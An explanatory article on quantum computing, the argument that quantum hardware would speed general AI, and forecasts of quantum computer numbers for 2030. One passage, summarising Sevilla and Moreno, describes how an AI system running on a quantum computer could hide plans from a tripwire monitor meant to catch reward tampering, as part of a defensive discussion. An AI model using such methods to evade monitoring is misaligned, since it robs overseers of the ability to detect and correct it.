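# Quantum computing forecasts for the 2030s and whether quantum hardware would speed the path to general AI

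## What quantum computers are and how they differ from ordinary ones

A quantum computer stores and processes information in objects that follow the laws of quantum physics, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A large, reliable one could finish calculations that no ordinary computer could, but only for a few kinds of problem, such as breaking common forms of encryption and simulating molecules. Most experts expect it to help modestly or not at all with many other problems. Today's machines make too many errors for long calculations.

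The physicist Richard Feynman often gets the credit for launching quantum computing with a 1981 talk on simulating physics with computers, according to *Quantum Computing Explained* from NIST, the US standards agency. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given large number. Much of the world's encryption depends on factoring being hard, so governments took an interest. Forecasters now expect thousands of quantum computers by about 2030, and some researchers argue that the machines will bring forward general AI, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. The significance of both claims depends on which machines one counts and what they are good at.

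### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

An ordinary, or classical, computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on quantum bits, or qubits. Each qubit has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. If both are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 36% and 64%. Measurement also erases the original amplitudes and leaves the qubit in the state measured.

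A qubit differs from a coin hidden under a cup because its amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers). Two contributions to the same outcome can therefore cancel, which probabilities never do.

A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes of one or a few qubits by a fixed rule. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns a 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. After one Hadamard gate, a qubit that started at 0 is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1. After two, with no measurement in between, it is always measured as 0, because the two routes to 1 contribute amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 contribute 1/2 each, which add up to 1. Tossing a coin a second time, by contrast, still gives a random result. Quantum algorithms depend on this adding and cancelling of amplitudes,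 which is called interference.

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each additional qubit doubles the number, so fifty qubits have about a quadrillion. Qubits can also be entangled. Suppose 00 and 11 each have amplitude 1/√2 and the other two combinations have zero. Measuring either qubit gives a random result, but the two results always agree, so the pair can't be fully described one qubit at a time. Two gates can make this state: a Hadamard on the first qubit, then a controlled-NOT, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1.

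### Why the machine does not try every answer at once

A single gate acts on all of a quantum computer's huge number of amplitudes together, but measuring n qubits returns only one string of n bits. A cleverer measurement would not get around this limit. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) cites Holevo's bound, a theorem by which n qubits can store only n retrievable classical bits. McKinsey's *What is quantum computing?* (2023) says, defensibly, that quantum computers can "explore a massive number of paths simultaneously", but it repeats a popular misunderstanding when it infers that they can be much faster for that reason, because it ignores the limit on what can be read out.

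If a quantum computer holds an equal superposition of all possible answers, measuring it yields a random one. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, anyone could pick a random answer without the computer. A useful algorithm has to arrange the interference so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right answer add up, without anyone knowing the right answer beforehand. Researchers know how to do that for factoring and some other problems with special mathematical structure.

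The best-known method that needs no such structure is a search algorithm. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, imagines a phone directory in random order with one entry to find. Take four entries. The algorithm starts with amplitude 1/2 on each and repeats two steps:

1. Flip the sign of the amplitude of the entry that satisfies the search condition. The amplitudes are now −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and their average is 1/4.
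2. Reflect every amplitude about that average, so that whatever was above it ends up the same distance below, and the reverse. The three wrong entries go from 1/2 to 0. The right one goes from −1/2 to 1.

One round makes the right answer certain, while an ordinary search may need three checks. The operator has to stop there, because a second round would return every amplitude to a size of 1/2 and reduce the chance of success to one in four.

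For a longer list of N entries, each early round adds roughly 2/√N to the amplitude of the right entry, so the number of rounds grows as √N. Searching a trillion entries takes about a million rounds, while an ordinary search checks half a trillion entries on average. Grover also cites a proof that any quantum method needs at least some fixed multiple of √N steps. This contradicts the popular idea that a quantum computer tries every entry at once, which would take only one step.

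### Types of machine

Machines that run whatever sequence of gates the programmer chooses are gate-based quantum computers. They differ in what serves as the qubit, and NIST lists six main types:

- Trapped-ion machines hold electrically charged atoms in a vacuum and control them with lasers or electromagnetic fields; their superpositions last long but their operations are slow.
- Neutral-atom machines use laser light to hold atoms without a charge.
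- Superconducting machines use small circuits on a chip near absolute zero, which work fast and lose their quantum states quickly.
- Semiconductor machines trap electrons in a material such as silicon.
- Photonic machines encode information in single particles of light.
- Topological machines would store information in the way that "quasiparticles", collective patterns of many electrons, braid around one another, which should protect it from some disturbances; in March 2025 NIST still described this type as hypothetical.

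Annealers work differently from gate-based machines. An annealer starts in the low-energy state of a simple system, and the operator then slowly introduces the parameters of the problem. If the change is slow enough, the system probably ends in a low-energy state of the problem, which corresponds to a good solution. D-Wave, which sells annealers, says in its documentation that it could scale them to far more qubits than gate-based machines because they implement only this algorithm. Its product page, *Address Complex Problems with Annealing Quantum Computing*, lists more than 4,400 qubits for the current model. That number is not comparable to a gate-based machine's qubit count, because an annealer cannot run the sequences of gates in Shor's or Grover's algorithm. D-Wave says that the two kinds of machine suit different problems, and it is also developing a gate-based one.

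Other quantum computers are small teaching devices. *SpinQ Gemini* (2021), by Hou, Feng and colleagues, describes a desktop machine from the Chinese company SpinQ. Its two qubits are the nuclei of a phosphorus and a hydrogen atom in a liquid sample. It weighs 55 kg, runs at room temperature and costs under $50,000. About one in fifty of its two-qubit gates goes wrong. The included software can simulate the same two qubits without errors on an ordinary PC, so the Gemini adds no computing power. *SpinQ Triangulum* (2022) presents a three-qubit successor, also for schools and colleges. Hou and colleagues, several of whom work for SpinQ, acknowledge that the underlying technology scales poorly. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the same of small Chinese systems that two Italian universities received.

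### Errors, and physical and logical qubits

Qubits are fragile. A stray electric or magnetic field, a temperature change or even a cosmic ray can act as an unwanted measurement and destroy a superposition, a process physicists call decoherence. Gates are also imperfect, since a laser pulse of slightly the wrong length leaves the amplitudes slightly off. NIST put the error rate of the best machines at roughly one in a thousand operations. *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues, 2025) reports about 6 errors per 10,000 uses of a typical two-qubit gate on one good trapped-ion machine. A classical computer makes around one error in a quintillion operations.

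If one in every thousand operations fails on average, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Useful algorithms need far more than 10,000 operations.

A classical computer can protect a bit from errors by storing three copies, 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability one in a thousand, the vote fails only when at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million. A quantum computer cannot use this method directly, because no operation can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the qubits to take the vote would destroy the superposition.

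Quantum error correction, which researchers proposed in the mid-1990s, gets around both obstacles. It spreads one qubit's two amplitudes over several qubits, in the simplest case putting one on 000 and the other on 111. The machine then checks only whether neighbouring qubits match. Without an error, they match in both 000 and 111, so the check reveals nothing about the amplitudes. If the middle qubit flips, it no longer matches either neighbour, so the machine can identify it and flip it back. This three-qubit code misses errors that change the sign of an amplitude, and codes that catch both kinds need more qubits. The checks also sometimes go wrong, so adding qubits helps only when the error rate is already low enough.

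A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as an ion or a circuit, that holds a quantum state and is prone to errors. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit built from many physical ones through error correction. Aaronson said in 2021 that each logical qubit could take anywhere from dozens to thousands of physical qubits. A fault-tolerant computer corrects errors while it computes, so that long calculations succeed. Almost all the hoped-for uses of quantum computers need logical qubits, but headlines usually give the number of physical qubits.

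### Kinds of quantum advantage

A quantum computer has an advantage when it beats the best known classical method on a stated task by a stated measure, such as time or memory. Speedups vary enormously in size.

Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup, reducing a task of N steps to about √N, so a trillion steps become about a million. Slow quantum operations limit the benefit. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares one classical chip with a hypothetical quantum computer of the coming decades that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes ten microseconds per logical gate. The classical chip performs more than ten billion times as many operations per second. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer is therefore faster only on problems that require it to evaluate a function more than ten billion times, which would take months even if each evaluation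 were a single multiplication. The comparison assumes that the classical chip can do its work in parallel. The quantum computer would compare better if it couldn't, but Hoefler, Häner and Troyer consider that case extremely unrealistic. They also expect classical machines to remain faster at searching real databases because they can read the data much more quickly.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) omits quadratic speedups for much the same reason. The omission is more significant because many of the contributors work at Google, Microsoft and other companies with a stake in quantum computing.

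In an exponential speedup, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem on a classical computer but only polynomially (as a fixed power, such as the cube) on a quantum one. A drop from polynomial to logarithmic growth also counts. The clearest case in the compendium is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem that protects many encrypted connections. For a 256-bit key, the best general classical attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, a number with 39 digits. Doubling the key length squares that number, but it only multiplies the number of steps by eight for a quantum attack whose steps grow as the cube of the key length. Factoring gets the slightly weaker label "superpolynomial" because the number of steps in the best classical methods grows more slowly than an exponential, though these methods are still hopeless for large keys. These comparisons use the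 best classical algorithms known, and somebody may find better ones. Aaronson notes that this has happened repeatedly to conjectured quantum speedups.

A quantum computer has a memory advantage when it needs far less memory than a classical computer for the same task, whether or not it is faster. Kretschmer and colleagues, who work at the University of Texas at Austin and the hardware maker Quantinuum, demonstrated one with 12 qubits. In their task, the machine first receives the description of a random quantum state. It then receives a randomly chosen measurement and has to output strings of bits that this measurement would be likely to give. The memory counted is what the machine stores between these two stages. The quantum machine stores the state itself, while a classical machine has to store information that will work for any measurement it might receive. They proved that a classical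 machine needs at least 62 bits to match their results and showed that 382 are enough.

Sixty-two bits is very little, but the requirement grows exponentially and would be at least 1.1 million bits with 26 nearly perfect qubits. This minimum is proven for all classical methods, so no future algorithm can remove it. Holevo's bound still holds, since the 12 qubits can be measured only once, which yields 12 bits and uses them up. The team acknowledges a loophole in the experiment. It generated the random measurements before preparing the states, so in principle the machine could have had information about them in advance.

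### The computation inside today's AI

Today's AI runs on classical chips, which spend most of their work on multiplying very large matrices, or tables of numbers. A neural network turns text or an image into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a series of matrices of adjustable values, with simple operations in between. Training compares the output with the data, adjusts the values to reduce the error, and repeats this over data sets that can run to trillions of words. Graphics chips suit this job well. Hoefler and colleagues took Nvidia's A100 as their model, though newer chips have since overtaken it. It does about 195 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add operations per second, against 10,500 for their imagined quantum computer, and takes in data 10,000 times faster. Moving this arithmetic onto quantum hardware would therefore not speed up AI. A gain would have to come from an algorithm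 that needs far fewer steps or far less memory, or from something quantum computers produce outside training, such as better simulations of molecules.

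## The argument that quantum hardware would speed general AI

Some researchers expect quantum computers to bring general AI sooner. They reason that AI has improved largely because computers have, and that ordinary chips are becoming too expensive and power-hungry to keep improving at the same pace, so quantum hardware will have to take over. The idea goes back to the 1990s, though its early versions were much weaker than later citations suggest.

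### Early mentions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecast of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, on ordinary chips. The paper mentions quantum computing only in a note, as something that "maybe" deserves consideration in the longer term, although later writers have credited Bostrom with tying superintelligence to progress in quantum technology. He estimated that a machine would need between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second to match the human brain, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would bring supercomputers to the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and to the higher one between 2015 and 2024. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L, a conventional supercomputer, had already passed the lower figure.

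The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says hardly more about the idea in his chapter of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). He lists "maybe quantum computing" with genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and other technologies that he expects to play a part in the "Singularity", a period of runaway technological change. He gives five reasons to expect general AI soon: powerful computers and networks, better algorithms, mature robots and virtual worlds, advances in cognitive science, and the internet as a tool for collaboration. None of them involves quantum computers, although he mentions elsewhere that some were already on sale.

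### Google's case for quantum machine learning

Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum laboratory in 2012, argued in *Machine Learning with Quantum Algorithms* (2009) that machine learning often involves picking the best of an enormous number of combinations. He argued that the hardest such problems would need server farms too large for anyone to build. His team used a D-Wave annealer to train a program that spots cars in photographs, and he reported that it did better than detectors the team had trained with classical methods in Google's data centres. He also acknowledged that physicists were still working out whether the D-Wave chip behaved as a quantum device should, so the result couldn't show that quantum effects had helped.

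In *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab*, Neven (2013) explained the expected benefit with a landscape of hills and valleys. Each point stands for one possible version of a model, and the lowest point is the best version. Gradient descent, the usual training method, walks downhill from a random start and can get stuck in a valley that isn't the deepest. A quantum computer has some chance of "tunnelling" through a ridge into a lower valley. Neven hoped for better models in speech recognition, web search and protein folding. All three have since improved greatly on classical hardware, with networks trained by gradient descent.

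By December 2024 he was emphasising other benefits. In Google's *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*, he explains that he left AI for quantum computing because he expects advanced AI to gain a lot from it. He says quantum computers would collect training data that classical machines can't produce, train certain kinds of model, and simulate systems in which quantum effects matter.

### The 2026 essay

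*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, gives the fullest statement of the argument. Both writers have a stake in the conclusion. Neven still leads Google's quantum laboratory, and Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, cofounded a quantum networking company. They use "Quantum AI" to mean AI with access to quantum computers, which could be a classical system that hands certain tasks to a quantum processor.

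Spiropulu and Neven begin with the history of AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957, and they think today's language models are not fundamentally different from it. The main training method dates from the 1970s and 1980s. In their account, most of the remaining progress came from faster hardware and larger data sets, though they grant that some later inventions mattered.

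Cost and energy are now limiting the scaling of AI models. Generating one image takes an estimated 10 watt-hours, roughly a phone charge, and training a large language model takes an estimated 10 gigawatt-hours, the output of a nuclear power plant over ten hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that training costs about a million dollars, far less than the chips. Energy is a more serious constraint for companies that train many models, or much larger ones, and have to find the power plants to supply them.

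Spiropulu and Neven also make an argument from physics that doesn't depend on cost. Information always has a physical form, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform, and quantum physics permits operations that classical machines lack. They conclude that the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest kind of computation that physics allows. This conclusion also assumes that the extra operations help AI enough to justify using quantum hardware. A quantum computer can run any classical program, but far more slowly than a classical chip, so it is useful only for tasks that exploit the extra operations.

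The essay describes several ways in which AI could benefit:

- **Solving hard problems on request.** Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. They also expect better solutions to optimisation problems, such as those in engineering and finance. An AI system with such a tool would be more valuable than one without it. But human experts can't factor these numbers either, so general AI doesn't require the ability.
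- **Producing training data.** Classical computers struggle to simulate strongly interacting electrons accurately, which limits the data from which AI models learn chemistry. Some experiments can't fill the gap. Conditions inside fusion fuel just before ignition last for billionths of a second or less, and the essay puts the cost of one full second of such data at hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could simulate them instead.
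- **Cutting the cost of learning.** Quantum algorithms might train some neural networks in far fewer steps, store large data sets in far less memory, or reduce the traffic between data centres.

AI also helps quantum computing. AlphaQubit, a neural network from Google, uses the results of a quantum computer's error checks to work out which errors have probably occurred. Its developers trained it first on simulated errors, which they could produce in bulk, and then on data from real hardware. It made fewer mistakes than the best human-designed methods. Spiropulu and Neven expect a virtuous cycle in which each technology improves the other. So far, most of the practical help has gone from AI to quantum computing. Rapid progress in AI could therefore lead to useful quantum computers sooner, even if they do nothing to speed up AI.

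The essay is more cautious about machine learning than its title suggests. Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most classical methods, often with a theoretical reason to expect better results. Spiropulu and Neven answer "We don't know yet" to the question of whether these advantages matter in practice. Machine learning proceeds by trial and error, and researchers can't run the trials until quantum computers can handle data sets of a realistic size. Spiropulu and Neven are also modest about timing, predicting that AI will have become Quantum AI by its hundredth anniversary in the 2050s.

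### What has to be true

For quantum hardware to hasten general AI by speeding up its computation, four things have to be true:

1. Useful quantum computers arrive before general AI does.
2. A shortage of computation is what holds AI back.
3. Quantum algorithms speed up the computation that AI needs.
4. The gain survives all the overheads, including slow gates, error correction, and getting data in and results out.

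The evidence on whether useful quantum computers will arrive before general AI includes laboratory results on error correction, estimates of how large a useful machine must be, company roadmaps and AI forecasts. Spiropulu and Neven's forecast does not help the argument, since many forecasters expect general AI well before the 2050s.

The history of scaling is good evidence that computation matters, but weaker evidence that it is the main obstacle now, because a shortage of data or ideas could also slow AI. Software can also relieve a shortage of computation. *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes compressing language models with tensor networks, a mathematical method from quantum physics that runs on ordinary chips. Some research has found that this compression cuts memory and computing needs by a factor of 10 to 100, often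 with only a modest loss of accuracy after further training.

Researchers can sometimes prove whether a quantum algorithm takes fewer steps on a particular task, but where no theorem applies they have to find out by experiment. Spiropulu and Neven include many qualifications in their own survey of algorithms. For optimisation, they report that speedups better than quadratic have been established only for very specific problems. They also describe a much larger speedup for one kind of pattern matching, but that kind may never come up naturally.

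Hoefler and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would have to run for months to overtake a single classical chip. Loading data is another obstacle. The training algorithm in the essay relies on quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that looks up many stored items in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a fast, fault-tolerant QRAM at a reasonable cost. The OECD post also lists slow data transfer as a bottleneck, and reports that experts don't expect widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within the next decade.

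All four conditions have to hold. If each has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 24%.

Quantum computers could also help AI development without running any part of an AI system, by supplying data about molecules or helping physicists find materials for better classical chips. This could help even if quantum algorithms can't speed up training. But it would speed progress only if the machines arrive in time and a lack of such data or materials is holding AI back. Any new material would also take years to get from a simulation into a chip factory.

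### The opposing case

The physicist Chad Orzel (2025) rejects this argument in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* and advises readers to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI. He argues that quantum computers speed up only problems with the right structure, such as factoring, and that most problems lack it. A quantum computer could run a phone game, and so could someone turning over pennies according to the right rules, but the quantum computer would take the same steps as a phone, much more slowly. Language models need an enormous number of steps and a lot of data, and a small number of slow qubits would help with neither.

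Orzel considers the reply that AI and quantum mechanics both consist largely of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. He answers that it isn't clear whether AI involves the right kind of linear algebra, and that any benefit would require far more and far better qubits than exist. His answer is convincing about present machines, but it doesn't rule out a future quantum algorithm that would help AI. His rule of thumb would also lead readers to ignore proofs that quantum computers have an advantage on particular learning tasks.

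Sevilla and Moreno (2019) took a more moderate view in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*. They concluded that most people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, don't need to understand quantum computing. A quantum computer can serve as a "black box accelerator", which runs some algorithms faster but doesn't help anyone work out which algorithm to write. They thought alignment mainly lacked a precise statement of the problem, and they knew of no case in which quantum computing had led to that kind of insight.

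They apply the same reasoning to AI capabilities. Quantum computing is unlikely to produce new ideas about intelligence, but it might make some algorithms practical that researchers had dismissed as too slow. This worries them because brute-force search could then replace methods that people understand better.

Sevilla and Moreno also found an exception in the monitoring of AI systems. Some safety proposals rely on a tripwire that inspects an AI system's internal state and raises an alarm if it tries to tamper with its own reward. Measuring a quantum computer mid-calculation disturbs it, so a monitor could efficiently read only its inputs and outputs. A classical system could also hide its plans by encrypting them, but needless encryption would look suspicious, whereas a quantum system would have an innocent reason to use superposition. Sevilla and Moreno suggested building the tripwire into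 the quantum calculation as an extra qubit that flags trouble. They left open whether reliable quantum computers would arrive before general AI.

### Problems that no classical computer can solve

Some theorists suggest that a quantum computer could not only work faster but also solve problems that no classical computer can solve in any amount of time, an ability known as hypercomputation. The best-known such problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

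Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could always tell correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to check its own behaviour, then runs for ever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program can't exist.

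Quantum computers can't get around this proof, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one by listing all its amplitudes, to as many digits as necessary, and updating the list after every gate. The length of the list soon makes the simulation hopelessly slow, but it still finishes if the quantum calculation does. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a classical one could too. Sevilla and Moreno conclude that quantum computers are at most exponentially faster. Those who hope for a way around the proof often argue that a single qubit could in theory hold unlimited information, since an amplitude can take any of infinitely many values. But no device can set an amplitude with infinite precision, and Holevo's bound allows only one retrievable bit per qubit.

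Critics argue that quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence because runaway technological growth would require computing beyond the limits of classical machines, and quantum computers have the same limits. They add that quantum computers probably can't efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists agree on this point.

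The critics are right about hypercomputation, but their conclusion doesn't follow. Human experts can't solve the halting problem in general, so an AI system doesn't need to solve it to match or surpass them. Faster hardware can also matter a great deal without changing what is computable. A 1960s mainframe with enough time and memory could have computed anything that the graphics chips behind modern AI can, so the critics' reasoning would imply that those chips couldn't have contributed to AI either.

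The point about NP is more relevant, because it concerns speed. But training a neural network requires a good solution, not a perfect one, and even a modest speedup in finding good solutions could be valuable. The point therefore doesn't refute the argument for acceleration, which still depends on whether quantum algorithms speed up the computations AI uses. When Spiropulu and Neven call a problem classically intractable, they mean that the steps or memory it needs grow too quickly with its size, so they don't rely on hypercomputation.

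### Whether minds need quantum physics

If human thought depended on quantum effects in the brain, classical computers might never reach general AI. The physicist Roger Penrose gave this idea its best-known form in 1989. He started from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following such rules, and no algorithm can reproduce it. The usual objection is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and people may have no way to know whether the rules their own brains follow are consistent.

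Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the quantum process takes place in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Superpositions there would collapse through an unknown effect of gravity that no algorithm can simulate, and each collapse would produce a moment of consciousness. Bostrom called it implausible that the brain uses quantum states in microtubules for high-level thought. Even if Penrose and Hameroff were right, the quantum computers that companies are building wouldn't help, because a classical computer can simulate everything these machines do. Under their theory, a machine with a mind would need hardware that used the new physics.

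The brain is also poorly suited to maintaining superpositions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the surroundings would destroy superpositions in the brain within about 10<sup>−13</sup> to 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. Neurons operate over a thousandth to a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues objected that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. They calculated a lifetime of 10 to 100 microseconds, still at least ten times shorter than the timescales of neurons. They also proposed further ways cells might extend it.

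More recent experiments have found hints of quantum behaviour in microtubules. New Scientist (2024) describes one by the chemist Gregory Scholes and colleagues, in which energy spread about five times further along microtubules than classical calculations predicted. Two anaesthetics reduced the distance from 7 to 6 nanometres. The microtubules were in test tubes, not living neurons, and a typical neuron's body is more than a thousand times wider than 7 nanometres. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* reports that rats took longer to lose consciousness after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. This result fits the idea that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but they could do so through ordinary chemistry.

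In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) proposed a different theory, in which a moment of consciousness occurs when a superposition forms. They would eventually like to test it by linking a human brain to a quantum computer, so that the two share quantum states, and seeing whether the person's experience expands in a controlled way. They suggest starting by exposing fruit flies and brain organoids (small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue) to different isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas. These isotopes have nearly identical chemistry, but only some have nuclei with a quantum property called spin. If spin changed the strength of the anaesthetic, a quantum property would be affecting consciousness, or at least anaesthesia.

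Li and colleagues had already found such a difference in an experiment on mice, described in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018). They divided 80 male mice among four isotopes and estimated the concentration of each at which half the mice could no longer turn over within ten seconds of being put on their backs. The estimates were 70% and 72% for the two isotopes without spin, and 99% and 105% for the two with it. A gas can't make up 105% of the air at normal pressure, so the last figure looks like an extrapolation.

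Even if the difference is real, it needn't mean the brain performs quantum computation. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021) offers an explanation from spin chemistry. Some reactions pass through a stage with two unpaired electrons, and the spin of a nearby nucleus can change which products form. This is a quantum effect, but a brain simulation could represent it as a change in reaction rate.

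Nobody has yet published a successful replication. Spiropulu and Neven mention early, unpublished data that also show a difference between isotopes. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) lists the results of the proposed organoid and fruit-fly experiments as still to come.

These experiments all concern consciousness, but general AI depends on what a system can do. Spiropulu and Neven connect the theory mainly to expanding human consciousness. AI on classical chips has taken on much of the work that Penrose's argument was about, and by late 2026 it was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Anyone who holds that such thinking needs quantum effects now has to identify intellectual work that classical AI can't do and explain why that work requires quantum physics.

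## How many quantum computers exist and how many are forecast for 2030

Nobody keeps a complete register of quantum computers. Public records show about 162 machines sold or leased by early 2026. Estimates of the worldwide total range from about 100 to about 1,000, largely because people disagree about what to include. In the best-known forecast, the consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2020 that 2,000 to 5,000 would be operating by 2030. Sales are far below the pace needed to reach that range.

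### Where the forecast came from

Alexandre Ménard, Ivan Ostojic, Mark Patel and Daniel Volz published the estimate in *A game plan for quantum computing* (McKinsey Quarterly, 6 February 2020). They warned that progress might be slow and that "only 2,000 to 5,000 quantum computers will be operational" by 2030. They meant the number to sound small, and they didn't assume the machines could solve the most complex problems, for which the hardware and software might not exist until 2035 or later.

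The only method the forecasters describe is talking to "dozens of experts". They don't give a count for 2020, explain how the interviews led to the range, or specify whether the range counts annealers, teaching devices and laboratory prototypes. Without a definition, people could disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast came true.

A month later, *The next tech revolution* (Hazan, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) repeated the range and kept the warning about 2035. In April, Consultancy.uk's *Quantum computing market to reach $1 trillion by 2035* (2020) left out the warning and presented the range as a sign that adoption could move very quickly, whereas McKinsey had presented it as a sign of slow progress. The Quantum Insider, a trade publication, was more sceptical about McKinsey's figures and pointed out that somebody first had to build a quantum computer that did something better than existing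 technology, but it also omitted the warning when it repeated the range. Wayne State University's *Quantum Computing Statistics / Forecast* and a list of statistics from the research site AIMultiple also give the range without the warning, and both credit Consultancy as well as McKinsey. AIMultiple's list includes events from May 2026, so readers can easily mistake the six-year-old estimate for a current one.

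In its May 2023 explainer, McKinsey estimated that "only about 5,000" quantum computers would be operational by 2030. This was the top of its original range, and McKinsey gave no reason for the change. The explainer kept the warning about 2035. In April 2024, McKinsey revised the explainer and replaced the count with a survey on when a fault-tolerant computer will arrive.

### Recorded sales

The Quantum Insider's *How many quantum computers have been sold?* (2026) lists 204 public deals from 2013 to early 2026, including 144 sales and 18 leases. Most of the others are research contracts and cloud-access agreements. Each deal has a public source, a named vendor and a named or described customer. The median deal is worth about $10 million.

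There were four or five deals a year from 2019 to 2021. The number jumped to 33 in 2022, when European and Asian governments began buying machines instead of only funding research. It rose to 36 in 2023 and peaked at 54 in 2024, then fell to 39 in 2025. There were 12 deals in the first quarter of 2026.

Public institutions such as supercomputing centres, universities and defence laboratories account for about 85% of the deals, according to The Quantum Insider's *Who buys quantum computers?* (2026). Europe has 118 of them, more than the Americas and Asia-Pacific combined. Most companies that use quantum computers do so through the cloud or in pilot projects with vendors. Sales therefore depend heavily on government budgets, and commercial use can grow a lot without many more machines.

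The list gives a minimum count of orders, because vendors don't announce every sale, particularly to defence customers. Chinese domestic sales appear only if somebody makes them public. The list also leaves out machines that companies build for their own use.

It is less reliable as a minimum for working machines. According to The Quantum Insider's *In Initial Stages of Quantum Computing Commercialization, Sales Stats Show IBM Leads*, its sales data record new orders, and many machines arrive years after the announcement. Some of the machines ordered since 2013 have probably also reached the end of their service lives.

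### The pace needed to reach the forecast

If every sale or lease put one machine into service and all 162 still work, reaching 2,000 machines by the end of 2030 would take another 1,838. That is about 390 a year over the four and three-quarter years from the end of March 2026, or seven times the 2024 peak. Reaching 5,000 would take another 4,838, or about 1,020 a year, nineteen times the peak. These multiples may be slightly too low, because some of the 54 deals in 2024 may not have been sales or leases. If orders returned to the 2024 rate for the whole period, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 420.

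Sales fell by 28% in 2025, to 39 deals. At a constant growth rate, they would have to grow by almost 90% a year from there to reach the lower figure and by about 135% a year to reach the higher one.

The jump in 2022, which was also about sevenfold, is the strongest evidence that such growth is possible. But it started from a handful of deals, and many of the buyers were national programmes making their first purchases. A second jump of that size would have to start from 40 or 50 deals a year, and the new level would have to last until 2030.

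### Makers' own machines and teaching devices

The largest known group of machines missing from the sales list belongs to IBM. In June, IBM (2026) announced that it had deployed over 90 quantum systems, through the cloud and at customers' sites, more than the rest of the industry combined. That claim is hard to reconcile with the sales list, where other makers account for at least 150 of the 162 machines sold or leased. IBM has 12 deals on the list, compared with 25 for the Finnish company IQM, 19 for IonQ and 15 for D-Wave. IBM may be excluding annealers, small machines and undelivered orders, but it didn't define what it counts in the announcement.

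Not all 90 are necessarily running. IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing* lists 60 devices with fewer than 100 qubits since 2016, more than 30 larger ones since 2022, and just over 2,300 qubits available now. IBM's current models have 120 to 156 qubits each, so that total amounts to only 15 to 19 machines. It may leave out some machines reserved for single customers, but IBM has probably retired many of the 90.

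Counting teaching devices changes the total much more. SpinQ's *How Many Quantum Computers Are There in 2025?* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 quantum computers existed in March 2025. Around 100 were working superconducting machines, and around 300 used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the technology in SpinQ's own two-qubit and three-qubit teaching devices. Most of the others were still in development or testing. The same page puts the number in use at 100 to 200 and gives no source for either estimate.

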